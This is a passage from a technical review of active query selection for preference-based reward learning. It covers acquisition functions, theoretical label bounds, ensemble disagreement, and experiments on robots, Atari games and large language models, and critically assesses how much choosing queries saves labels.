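Adding the best pair at each step can miss the best batch of a given size, but it guarantees at least 63% of that batch's information gain, because each new pair adds less to the determinant's logarithm as the batch grows. The guarantee for volume removal is much weaker. Bıyık and Sadigh proved that, with batches of ten, greedy selection and successive elimination remove 95% as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they can ask 30 times as many queries. Their proof assumes that nine of the ten queries in each batch provide no information, so actual performance should be much better.

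### Learning only what affects behaviour

Choosing queries by mutual information gives equal value to reducing uncertainty about any weight. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues argue in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) that this wastes queries, because many different weights can produce the same behaviour. A query about a weight that affects only a few trajectories can score as highly as one about a weight that affects them all.

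One earlier remedy is to find two plausible reward functions for which acting on the wrong one would lose the most reward, then ask the rater to compare the best trajectory under each. This finds the best trajectory with fewer queries than choosing queries by mutual information does. But the program has to solve for the best trajectory under every reward function it considers, which is often impractical.

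Ellis and colleagues let the designer specify what it means for two reward functions to agree. The measure f(w, w′) might be high when the weights w and w′ lead to the same answers on a set of comparisons, or the same ranking of trajectories. The program then looks for the query whose answer will make the remaining reward functions agree most:

score = Σ over answers q of mean[ P(q | w) P(q | w′) f(w, w′) ] / mean[ P(q | w) ]

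The averages are over reward functions drawn from the current distribution. In the route example, let f be 1 when two reward functions favour the same route and 0 otherwise. Two random draws initially agree half the time. A label for Pair B raises this to 82%, while a label for Pair A leaves it at 50%. If both possible reward functions favour the same route, every query scores 1 and no further query is needed. Mutual information is the special case in which f is the logarithm of a reward function's probability after the answer.

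In three experiments, simulated raters answered queries in one setting and the researchers tested the learned reward in another. One experiment used artificial features. Another used a robot arm that feeds a patient, with queries about one model of arm and tests on another. The third used Reddit comments, with queries about veterinary advice and tests on philosophy. Rewards learned with the new method transferred up to 85% better than those learned with mutual information.

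This supports the argument less than it seems to. The new method measured agreement on examples from the setting where the reward would be used, while mutual information used no information about that setting. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from this extra information rather than from ignoring irrelevant weights. The researchers also compared reward functions, not policies trained on them. Their method needs samples from a full probability distribution over rewards, and they leave extending it to large neural networks to future work.

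### What the theorems guarantee

Theorems about active querying usually assume the Bradley-Terry model and a linear reward with d known features. Many of their bounds contain a factor κ, which is 1/(p(1 − p)) for the most one-sided pair. It is 4 when every pair is evenly matched and grows exponentially with the largest difference in scores, reaching about 22,000 for a difference of ten points. The figures below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the number of labels grows and can't be used to decide how many a developer should buy.

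Choosing prompts at random can fail badly. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example in which one prompt is unlike all the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts with two responses each and a budget of 100 labels. On 9,999 prompts, the better response has more of feature 1 and the same amount of feature 2. On the remaining prompt, the better response has less of feature 1 but much more of feature 2. The better response's true reward is 9.2 points higher on every prompt.

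A random sample of 100 prompts misses the odd one 99% of the time. The labels then show only that feature 1 is good, so the reward model puts all its weight on that feature and picks the wrong response to the odd prompt. This happens about 98% of the time, after allowing for the rare case in which a rater picks the worse response.

Das and colleagues measure success by the prompt with the largest loss. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is less than a thousandth of a point. The theorem therefore matters most when a bad response to a rare prompt would have serious consequences, such as a response to an unusual request for dangerous information.

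Their own method asks about the prompt and pair of responses with the most uncertain difference in score. In the example, it would reach the odd prompt by its second query, because no earlier label could have tested feature 2. They prove that the loss on the worst prompt shrinks at least as fast as d√(κ/T), where T is the number of labels. But the bound is too loose to explain the method's success in the example, where κ is about 100 million. With 100 labels, the formula gives a loss of 2,000 points, far above the 9.2 points lost by random sampling.

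When prompts arrive one after another, a program can also skip some comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) request a label only when the uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold. They prove that the total number of queries stays below about d²/Δ², however many prompts arrive, where d is the number of features and Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse response to it. With ten features and a Δ of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 queries, and halving Δ quadruples the number.

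The result requires Δ to be above zero, and Δ must be known in advance to set the program's threshold. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a range of values when it is unknown. A language model can write so many responses to a prompt that some will almost tie with the best, which makes Δ tiny and the bound very large. Without such an assumption, selection cannot always reduce the number of queries. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, a program whose total loss over T rounds grows in proportion to √T needs a number of queries proportional to T.

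Robots pose another difficulty because a program cannot show a rater a situation that the robot doesn't know how to reach. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) therefore have the program explore before it asks for any labels, to learn how actions change the environment. The program then finds pairs of policies whose expected features differ in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs each pair to produce trajectories. People label all the trajectories in one session, and the program fits a reward to the labels and uses it to compute a policy.

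The number of labels this method needs to come within ε of the best policy grows as κ²d²/ε², with further factors for the length of a trajectory and the size of the features and weights. It doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment. In an earlier method that collected a label after every pair of trajectories, the number of labels also grew with the square of the number of states, because people had to label even the trajectories that served only to explore. Exploring first also lets researchers reuse the same trajectories to learn other rewards, but the choice of trajectories can't adapt to raters' labels.

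The factor κ² makes the guarantee weak when total rewards can be large. Zhan and colleagues show that comparing single actions can help, because one bad action usually lowers the total reward by much less than its full amount. But the rater then has to judge how each action would turn out if the robot behaved perfectly afterwards, which may be harder than comparing two finished trajectories.

Finding the most informative pair of policies is also computationally intractable in general. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid the search by drawing a random set of weights from the plausible region, training a policy for those weights by ordinary reinforcement learning, and comparing its behaviour with the previous policy's. A version that collects a label in every round needs about κd³/ε² labels. Compared with the bound for exploring first, this bound has κ instead of κ² but an extra factor of d.

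All these bounds describe the worst case for a given number of features, and many real problems are easier. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim to predict the better item in every pair, and prove a bound that depends on the particular pairs in the pool. They point out that D-optimal design is based only on how uncertain a score difference is, not on whether the uncertainty could change which item comes out ahead. The same is true of G-optimal design, which minimises the largest uncertainty over all pairs.

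Suppose the program estimates one difference as 3 points, give or take 2, and another as 0.2 points, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is more uncertain, but its sign is already clear. Zhao and Jun would ask about the second, because its range includes zero. Their simplest rule scores each pair by

remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated difference|

which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

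The new rule can need far fewer labels when only a few pairs are close. In their example, each of d pairs tests a different weight, and every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A rule based only on uncertainty spreads its queries evenly and needs about d/ε² labels. The new rule settles the easy pairs quickly and needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the formulas give 10,000 and 200 labels.

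For pools in general, Zhao and Jun prove their bound for a more elaborate algorithm. They also show that, when score differences are moderate, no method that is reliable on every pool could improve much on the bound's main term. However, the algorithm begins with an impractically long warm-up phase, which by their formula requires more than 2 million labels for ten features and 100 pairs at 95% confidence. The simple rule avoids this phase, but its advantage is proven only for the example with one small weight.

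Trying to predict every pair correctly also uses most of the queries on near-ties, if people can judge them at all. A policy that picks the slightly worse item of a near-tie loses almost nothing, so Ellis and colleagues' argument implies that many of those labels would be wasted unless the small differences add up to a change in behaviour.

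## Does asking where an ensemble disagrees save labels?

Acquisition functions such as mutual information need a probability distribution over reward functions. This distribution is practical to maintain for a linear reward with a handful of weights, but hard to maintain for a neural network, which may have thousands or billions. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting weights or in the labels they learn from. The members should predict the same winner between two clips if the labels collected so far determine which is better, but otherwise they can fit the labels equally well and still make different predictions. The variance of these predictions, called ensemble disagreement, therefore serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

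### How the program picks its queries

Christiano and colleagues used disagreement to choose queries for simulated robots and Atari games. Their program repeats four steps:

1. It trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the labels. The sampling is with replacement, so a sample contains some labels more than once and lacks others.
2. It cuts clips from the policy's latest behaviour and forms ten times as many pairs as the rater will see.
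3. Each reward model predicts the chance that the first clip in each pair wins.
4. The program sends the rater the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance among the three predictions.

If the three models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, the variance is 0.107. If all three say 50%, the variance is zero, and the program skips the pair even though none of them can predict the answer. Variance only roughly matches mutual information, which scores a small spread around 90% nearly three times as high as an equal spread around 50%.

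The program also spreads its queries over time. A quarter of the robot queries, and 500 of the 5,500 Atari queries, are about the behaviour of an untrained policy. The rest follow at a decreasing rate, so that the reward model is usable early and can still adapt as the policy reaches new situations. On Atari, the reward models train only on the latest 3,000 labels, which gives recent behaviour more weight.

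### Results on robots and Atari games

This procedure produced the 700 human labels used to train policies that nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robot tasks. The researchers also trained policies with a simulated rater, which always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human label was as useful as between half a simulated label and a whole one. But human labels did better on one task, a walking robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Policies trained with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The learned reward may have been easier to learn from, since it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before a true reward.

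Atari games were harder. With simulated labels, the method matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, approached it slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never matched it on Space Invaders or Breakout. Policies trained on 5,500 human labels often did about as well as those trained on 3,300 simulated ones. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels failed to beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human labels worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Each human result comes from a single run.

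Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that computing for one game cost about $25. At those prices, halving the number of labels would save about $18 per game, and extra computing could easily use up that saving.

### What happened without disagreement

Every run described so far used disagreement to choose queries, so none shows whether it helped. Christiano and colleagues tested this by removing one part of the method at a time and training new policies with simulated raters, using 700 labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. Replacing disagreement with random queries gave mixed results. They call their disagreement rule a crude approximation and report that it made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving, describing the same experiments, say it improved efficiency on about three quarters of the tasks. Each curve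 averages only three to five runs, so some of the differences in either direction may be due to chance.

Asking every question at the start gave poor results. In Pong, where a player scores when the opponent misses the ball, policies trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to win any, producing endless, identical volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because it was trained only on clips of an untrained policy. If those clips contained too little winning play, no acquisition function could have prevented this by choosing better among them.

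Clip length also mattered. When raters compared single frames of robot behaviour, the method would have needed many more labels to do as well. Longer clips provide more information per label but less per frame. Raters need some time to understand even the shortest clip, so the researchers chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

Three of the same researchers soon stopped using ensemble disagreement to choose clips on Atari. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, report that it did no better than random selection and slowed reward model training, but they give no figures for this comparison. In their experiments on nine games, they picked clips at random and used up to 6,800 labels per game.

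Demonstrations saved far more labels in that project. The policy first learned to imitate a human player, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. On Qbert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. On Montezuma's Revenge, where a policy has to explore a lot before it scores, comparisons alone led to no progress. An acquisition function can choose only among clips the policy produces, and here the policy rarely produced any worth comparing.

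In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) compared three rules for choosing queries on simulated robots: random selection, disagreement among three reward models, and uncertainty sampling. They used a simulated rater and ran each version ten times. Disagreement and uncertainty sampling beat random selection on Quadruped, a four-legged robot learning to walk, but neither did on the simpler Walker and Cheetah robots. PEBBLE lets the policy explore before the first query, so even random pairs show fairly varied behaviour.

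*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) still chooses queries by ensemble disagreement in every experiment, on the grounds that this reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison of sampling rules.

### Why it failed on a language model

Gleave and Irving tested choosing pairs of summaries by ensemble disagreement and found no benefit. Their reward models had 417 million parameters, and their pool held about 93,000 pairs that people had already compared. For each query, the program drew 16 pairs at random and used one of four rules to choose which pair's label to reveal: random selection, uncertainty sampling, disagreement, or Thompson sampling, which picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the item that member scores highest. The researchers trained five times with each rule. After 4,096 labels, compared with random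 selection, none of the other three rules had produced a significantly more accurate reward model, either on summaries of Reddit posts like those in training or on summaries of news articles.

Uncertainty sampling probably failed because it favours pairs on which people's preferences differ. Selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement is supposed to avoid this, so the researchers checked whether the disagreement measured what it was meant to measure.

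Human labels can't show whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error, because a single label doesn't reveal how likely the rater was to give it. The researchers therefore trained a simulated rater on the whole dataset, sampled its answers from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on some of those answers. For each test pair, they could then calculate the ensemble's true error, the gap between its predicted probabilities and the simulated rater's. The rank correlation between disagreement and error, which would be 1 if both ranked the pairs in the same order, was about 0.25 with three members. The best result was 0.36, with 42 members, so disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

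The researchers suspect that the ensemble's members were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained language model, with different random weights only in the final layer. Each member also trained on a different random half of the labels, but this did not significantly change the quality of the estimates. If pretraining leads every member to favour the longer of two summaries, they will all make the same mistake when the shorter one is better, and the variance will be close to zero on a pair where a label would help. The robot and Atari reward models had no shared pretraining, so they could differ more.

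Gleave and Irving did not test this explanation by pretraining several language models separately, but their results fit it. If predictions scatter like random draws from a normal distribution, a variance estimated from three of them has a standard error as large as the variance itself. With 42 predictions, the standard error falls to 22% of the variance. Removing most of this noise raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.36, so most of the problem must lie elsewhere. They suggest that thousands of members might be enough, but by the same calculation, the extra members would have little noise left to remove.

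Pretraining also lets a reward model learn from few labels, so moving the ensemble members further from the pretrained model would make them more varied but would give up some of that advantage. One option is to pretrain several smaller language models instead of a single large one. Another is to use members that need little compute, so that a program can run many of them. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses an epistemic neural network made of many small reward networks on top of one frozen language model, though all of them still depend on that model's features.

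The experiment may also understate what better queries could achieve. The program could choose only among existing pairs, and one that wrote its own summaries might have produced more informative pairs. If most pairs in the pool are about equally informative, no selection rule can do much better than random selection. Summarisation is also a narrow task compared with open conversation. The failure to beat random selection is therefore limited evidence against choosing queries for language models. The low correlation with error is stronger evidence against this kind of ensemble.

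### Asking about what the policy does now

PEBBLE saves environment steps by storing the policy's past behaviour and continuing to learn from it. It draws candidate queries from the same store, so many show things the policy no longer does. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is why elaborate selection rules often do little better than random selection. A label for an old clip may make the reward model more accurate overall without improving the scores the current policy is learning from.

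The problem appeared in a simple task where an agent crosses a flat square to reach a goal. Clips chosen at random or by ensemble disagreement typically came from places that the current policy no longer visited. Choosing clips at random from only recent behaviour led to much faster learning.

Their full method, query-policy alignment (QPA), trains one reward model instead of an ensemble and picks queries at random from the policy's ten most recent trajectories. With the same number of simulated labels, QPA clearly beat PEBBLE and the related method SURF, which both choose queries by disagreement, on six tasks in which simulated robots had to walk, run or stand. QPA's performance fell when the researchers took 20% or 50% of its queries from the whole store instead.

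Part of QPA's advantage comes from two changes besides its use of recent queries. Half of the policy's training data comes from recent behaviour, and the program cuts many shorter training pairs out of each labelled pair. When the researchers added the three changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped on their own, but QPA's full performance also depended on the change to the policy's training data.

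Old clips cannot explain all the disappointing results. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. took their candidates from recent behaviour, and Gleave and Irving's experiment did not involve a policy. Hu et al. acknowledge that the problem does not arise in methods that learn only from on-policy behaviour.

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, kept the ensemble and combined it with filters for relevance and variety. The program first measures how likely the current policy would be to repeat each stored trajectory, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities that it gives to the actions:

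relevance = Σ log π(action | situation)

Only trajectories with above-average totals can supply clips, and those with higher totals supply more. An old trajectory can therefore still supply clips if the current policy would take the same actions.

Next, the program drops every pair for which all three reward models favour the same clip. It ranks the remaining pairs by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. With three models, this is almost the same as ranking by variance, since for a given gap the standard deviation can vary by only about 15%. The researchers avoid uncertainty sampling, even though it did as well as disagreement in PEBBLE's tests. Uncertainty sampling selects some pairs that are hard to judge, which would burden a person but not a simulated rater that knows the true reward.

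Finally, the program groups pairs whose predicted difference in reward changes similarly from moment to moment, and selects one pair from each group for labeling. There are often fewer groups than queries allowed in that session, so the label budget lasts longer into training.

On seven simulated robot tasks, DUO generally did better than five other methods with the same label budget, though it finished slightly behind QPA on Cheetah. On a door-opening task, all the methods reached about the same level, but DUO did so with about 2,760 queries, while the others used nearly their whole budget of several thousand. When the simulated rater sometimes gave wrong answers, QPA did slightly better than DUO on Quadruped.

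Some of DUO's advantage came from asking questions later in training. When the researchers gave the other methods a similar schedule on Quadruped, all of them improved, though DUO stayed ahead. Performance dropped when they removed any one of DUO's three parts, including the uncertainty ranking, so disagreement seems to help once the candidates are relevant and varied. That drop is better evidence for using disagreement than DUO's lead over PEBBLE, which could have come entirely from the other two parts.

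There is much less evidence from people. One person, who already knew the task, answered 150 queries from DUO and 150 from PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. In ten trials, the robot trained with DUO succeeded every time, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand.

### Tracking uncertainty in one network

An ensemble takes a lot of computing because every member has to train on every new batch of labels. PreferenceEKF, which Zhou and Biyik (2026) present in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead keeps an approximate probability distribution over the weights of a single network. To keep this manageable, it lets the weights vary in only 200 directions.

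To find these directions, the program trains the network on eight labelled pairs, records the weights along the way, and looks for the directions in which they changed most. From then on, it describes the network by 200 numbers, z, which say how far to move in each direction from a fixed starting point:

weights = starting weights + A z

The matrix A holds the directions. The program keeps a normal distribution over z and updates it after each label with an extended Kalman filter, a method that engineers use to track things like the position of a vehicle from noisy measurements. The update to the average is

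new z = old z + K × (label − predicted probability)

so a surprising label moves the estimate further. The factor K is larger when z is more uncertain and when the prediction depends strongly on it. The filter also narrows the distribution in the directions that the label has tested. Each update uses only the newest label, so the program never has to retrain on the old ones. To choose the next query, it draws 100 networks from the distribution and calculates the mutual information from their predictions.

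Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each. The simulated rater gave the wrong answer roughly 5% to 15% of the time. PreferenceEKF predicted labels on new pairs at least as well as four other ways of representing uncertainty, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. However, choosing queries contributed very little to its success. The table shows how much each method gained from choosing queries by mutual information instead of at random. The score reflects how well the reward model predicted new labels over the 60 queries, and the p-value is the chance of seeing a gain at least that large if choosing made no difference.

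| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Normal distribution around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained the most from choosing its queries, which is good evidence that ensembles can find informative queries when the networks are small and start from different weights. But when both methods chose their queries, PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble. PreferenceEKF gained only 0.01 from choosing, which suggests that it would have beaten the ensemble even if its own queries had been random. With so few labels, how the model was fitted to them mattered more than how the queries were chosen.

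The choice of acquisition function also mattered. With disagreement instead of mutual information, neither PreferenceEKF nor the last-layer sampling method did better than with random queries. PreferenceEKF did especially badly on two tasks, twirling a pen with a simulated hand and navigating a large maze.

In a separate test, Zhou and Biyik replaced the simulated labels with labels from crowdworkers. None of the methods predicted these labels well, and none did better with chosen queries than with random ones. They suspect that the crowdworkers had conflicting preferences, which a single normal distribution cannot represent. Noise could also be part of the reason, because mistakes are unlikely to average out over only 60 labels.

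Even with simulated labels, reward models that made better predictions did not produce better policies. Policies trained on the different reward models performed about equally well, and they matched or fell slightly short of policies trained on the true reward. This test may have missed differences between the reward models, because the policies learned from fixed recordings of behaviour. When the recordings show expert behaviour, a policy can do well mainly by copying it, whatever scores the reward model gives.

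The reward models in the main tests were also tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 units. In a further test on three tasks with camera images, the researchers added a small reward network to a pretrained image model and tracked uncertainty only in the small network. Choosing queries helped on some tasks but not others. The researchers say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as language models.

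## Does choosing queries help when training large language models?

Gleave and Irving had failed to save labels on summaries, which left open whether any way of choosing queries would work for a language model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed to be the first substantial benefit. For each prompt, a small language model, Gemini Nano, generated 100 responses, an acquisition function picked two of them, and a simulated rater chose between the two. The researchers built the rater from a larger model, Gemini Pro, and trained it on Anthropic's human comparisons. The rater chose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry model. When shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice about 62% of the time, so its labels were roughly as noisy as those of Anthropic's crowdworkers.

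The researchers used the labels to train only a reward model and left Gemini Nano unchanged. To test the reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 new responses to each test prompt. They then measured how often the simulated rater preferred that response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

They represented uncertainty with an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input z alongside the prompt and the response. Each value of z gives a different plausible score for the same response, and the spread of these scores measures epistemic uncertainty. A simple example is an ensemble, where z selects which member gives the score. Theirs was an ensemble of ten small networks, which all took the output of the same frozen language model as input. A penalty for moving far from their random starting weights kept the networks different from one another.

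The researchers compared four ways of picking the two responses:

- Passive exploration takes two at random.
- Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model and favours responses with high scores.
- Infomax takes the pair with the greatest ensemble disagreement.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the favourite response of one randomly drawn member, then draws again until a member has a different favourite.

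Double Thompson sampling did best. Passive exploration needed 30,000 labels to reach a win rate that double Thompson sampling reached with about a tenth as many. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Ranking the poor responses doesn't help when the reward model only has to find the best of 100.

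This experiment also gave the acquisition function far more pairs to choose from than Gleave and Irving's did. Their program picked one of 16 existing pairs, while 100 responses to a prompt make 4,950 possible pairs.

### Training the policy as the labels arrive

Several of the same researchers later trained the language model as well. Asghari and colleagues used a policy with nine billion parameters from Google's Gemma family and 200,000 prompts, with one query per prompt. Their program repeats five steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

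1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. It draws each word or word fragment from its five likeliest options, so the responses vary.
2. An ensemble of 100 small reward networks predicts the winner of each of the 120 possible pairs.
3. The program sends the simulated rater the pair with the highest variance among the 100 predicted probabilities.
4. The 64 labels update the main reward model, including its underlying language model, and then each member of the ensemble.
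5. The reward model's scores update the policy.

Each ensemble member adds the output of a trained network to the output of a "prior" network with fixed random weights. The priors keep the members from all making the same prediction before there is evidence for it. Suppose one prior scores response A one point above response B, and another scores it one point below. Without relevant labels, the two members predict a 73% and a 27% chance that A wins. With training on labels for similar pairs, the trained networks learn to cancel the difference between the priors, and the disagreement fades. All 100 members together add well under 5% to the reward model's parameters, so they take much less compute than 100 separate models.

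The policy update raises or lowers the probability of a response Y according to how it compares with another response Y′:

signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

Without the last term, a response with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. Earlier online methods trained this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge. If ε were 0.05, the signals would be +0.35 and −0.25. This probably helps because lowering the probability of one response moves probability to other text, which may be worse. With the nudge, each pair on balance reinforces what the policy already writes. Stopping early or learning more slowly also limited the damage, but both gave worse policies.

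A single label supports a lot of policy training. For each labelled prompt, the policy learns from the pair of responses the rater saw and from a second pair, the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest among the 16. It then generates 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and learns from the reward model's scores alone.

### What fresh responses contribute

The saving of more than tenfold is relative to offline RLHF, which collects all its labels on the starting model's responses before training the policy. Labelling the current policy's responses can save labels even if the program picks pairs at random. Suppose the starting model gives a certain kind of good answer once in 1,000 responses. A thousand random pairs will contain about two such answers. If training on those labels makes them a hundred times as common, the next thousand pairs will contain about 200.

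*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves this advantage for a simple class of policies under the Bradley-Terry model. If a learner sees only the starting model's responses, the number of labels it needs grows at least as C/ε², where ε is the permitted error and C depends on how well those responses cover those of a better policy. On-policy learning can reduce this overhead exponentially. Offline training has another problem, according to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025). DPO and similar methods penalize drift from the starting model, but the penalty weakens once the policy has moved far away, where the offline labels are least informative.

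Fresh responses help only if the policy sometimes produces good ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that online comparisons can't make up for poor exploration when desirable behaviour rarely appears. In the experiments in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), online methods clearly beat offline ones but were often limited by the quality and variety of the model's own responses. That paper's method generates new responses only for prompts where it predicts a benefit, and it took 53% less time than online DPO, which applies DPO to labels on the current policy's responses.

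### How much of the saving comes from the queries?

Asghari and colleagues compared four training programs, which makes it possible to separate the choice of queries from online learning:

| Program | Who writes the responses | When the policy changes | How the program picks pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting model | After all the labels | At random |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest retrained policy | Every 25,600 labels | At random |
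| Online RLHF | Current policy | Every 64 labels | At random |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Every 64 labels | By ensemble disagreement |

Comparing the last two programs is the fairest test of choosing queries. Exploration also used a larger output network on its main reward model, but the researchers found that the larger network didn't help the other programs. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review from The Salt, notes that periodic and online RLHF both improved on offline RLHF but didn't match exploration. Choosing queries therefore saved more labels than online learning alone. But Asghari and colleagues give a multiple only for the saving over offline RLHF, so the tenfold figure overstates what choosing queries contributed by itself.

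The gap between offline and online RLHF also reflects more than the value of fresh responses. The online program trains its policy on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the offline program uses random pairs. Only the online program uses the nudge. Periodic RLHF would isolate the effect of fresh responses better, but it first retrains after 25,600 labels, so it can't show that effect within the first 20,000 labels.

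The separate reward model also matters. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy online without one, the best version they found improved somewhat on offline RLHF but was not competitive with their full online method. Zhang (2026, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*) ran controlled experiments on why repeated rounds of DPO beat a single offline round and found that an explicit preference model was a key factor. With a reward model, a label about one pair can change the scores of many other responses, including responses to unlabelled prompts.

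All these results depend on one simulated rater, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. It supplied every label and also judged the final policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. If its scores wrongly favor something, such as a certain format, a policy that quickly learns to produce it will look better. The same simulator judged all four programs, so the results fairly compare how fast each one learns to match the simulator, but they are weaker evidence of how fast each would learn what people prefer. The simulator's labels also follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the learning program assumes, and real raters' labels may not.

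### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that exploration with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion. They fitted the same kind of curve to both programs, where w is the win rate against the starting model after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%. The exponent b determines how quickly the policy's remaining losses disappear, since each doubling of the labels multiplies the loss rate, 1 − w, by 2^(−b). Setting the two curves equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match n labels with exploration:

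matching offline labels = constant × n^(b for exploration / b for offline)

At 20,000 exploration labels, the matching number is about 200,000. At one million, the projection puts it at one billion. Between these points, the number of exploration labels grows 50-fold and the number of offline labels 5,000-fold, so the ratio of the exponents is

log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

Each doubling of the labels with exploration would therefore have to reduce the losses as much as 2.2 doublings without it, and this would have to hold up to a billion offline labels. The projected saving is very sensitive to this ratio. Starting from the same tenfold saving at 20,000 labels, a ratio of 2 would give a 500-fold saving at one million labels and a ratio of 1.5 a 70-fold saving. With a ratio of 1, meaning equal exponents, the saving would stay at tenfold.

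The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, so the projection extends the exploration curve fivefold beyond the data and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If the starting model already gives the best possible answer to some prompts, a policy can at best tie on those, which counts as 50%, so the real curves must level off below 100%. Exploration's advantage will shrink if its curve levels off first. If offline RLHF levels off first, it may never match exploration, however many labels it gets, and the ratio between the two label counts would mean little.

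The curves in the 2024 experiment did level off, but the language model was fixed and only small networks were learning. The evidence supports The Salt's view that the saving measured in the simulator is solid, while the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation that needs more caution.

### When random selection did as well or better

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested query selection in online DPO and found little or no benefit. The experiments used four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. Training with and without query selection used the same label budget, and in both cases the labels were for the current policy's responses.

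Their selection rule has two steps. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those on which the policy's responses are least predictable. Among the responses to those prompts, it then picks the pairs with the largest gap between the scores that DPO derives from the policy's own probabilities. Reward models or models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives average win rates against the starting model over three runs, for a few of the combinations:

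| Policy and task | Labeller and judge | Random | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | Skywork, a strong reward model | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | DeBERTa, a weak reward model | 78.9% | 97.4% |

A win rate of 50% means that GPT-5 detected no improvement in the largest policy from training on the selected labels. Random selection also had the higher average in every other GPT-5 comparison on harmlessness and instructions. These results are worse for this rule than the "negligible improvements" that Oh and colleagues describe.

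The large gain in the last row comes mainly from avoiding failed runs. With random queries, Gemma-2B lost an average of 12.4 percentage points on standard tests of general ability, and the losses varied greatly between runs. With selected queries, it lost only 0.4 points. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise fragile training, but their results don't consistently support this. When Llama-3.2-3B learned to follow instructions from DeBERTa's labels, it lost an average of 9.4 points with selected queries but gained 1.1 with random ones. Each average covers only three runs, so one failed run can determine the result.

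Win rates could also give no sign that a model had collapsed. In one run with a safety reward model as the judge, Gemma-2B's win rate rose above 70%, but the model ended up giving an empty response to each of 16 sample prompts.

Oh and colleagues attribute the strength of random selection to pretraining and to the variety of the current policy's responses. Their choice of rule could also explain it. When the gap is large, the policy's scores already predict a clear winner, so the policy learns much from the label only if the scores are wrong, which is most likely early in training.

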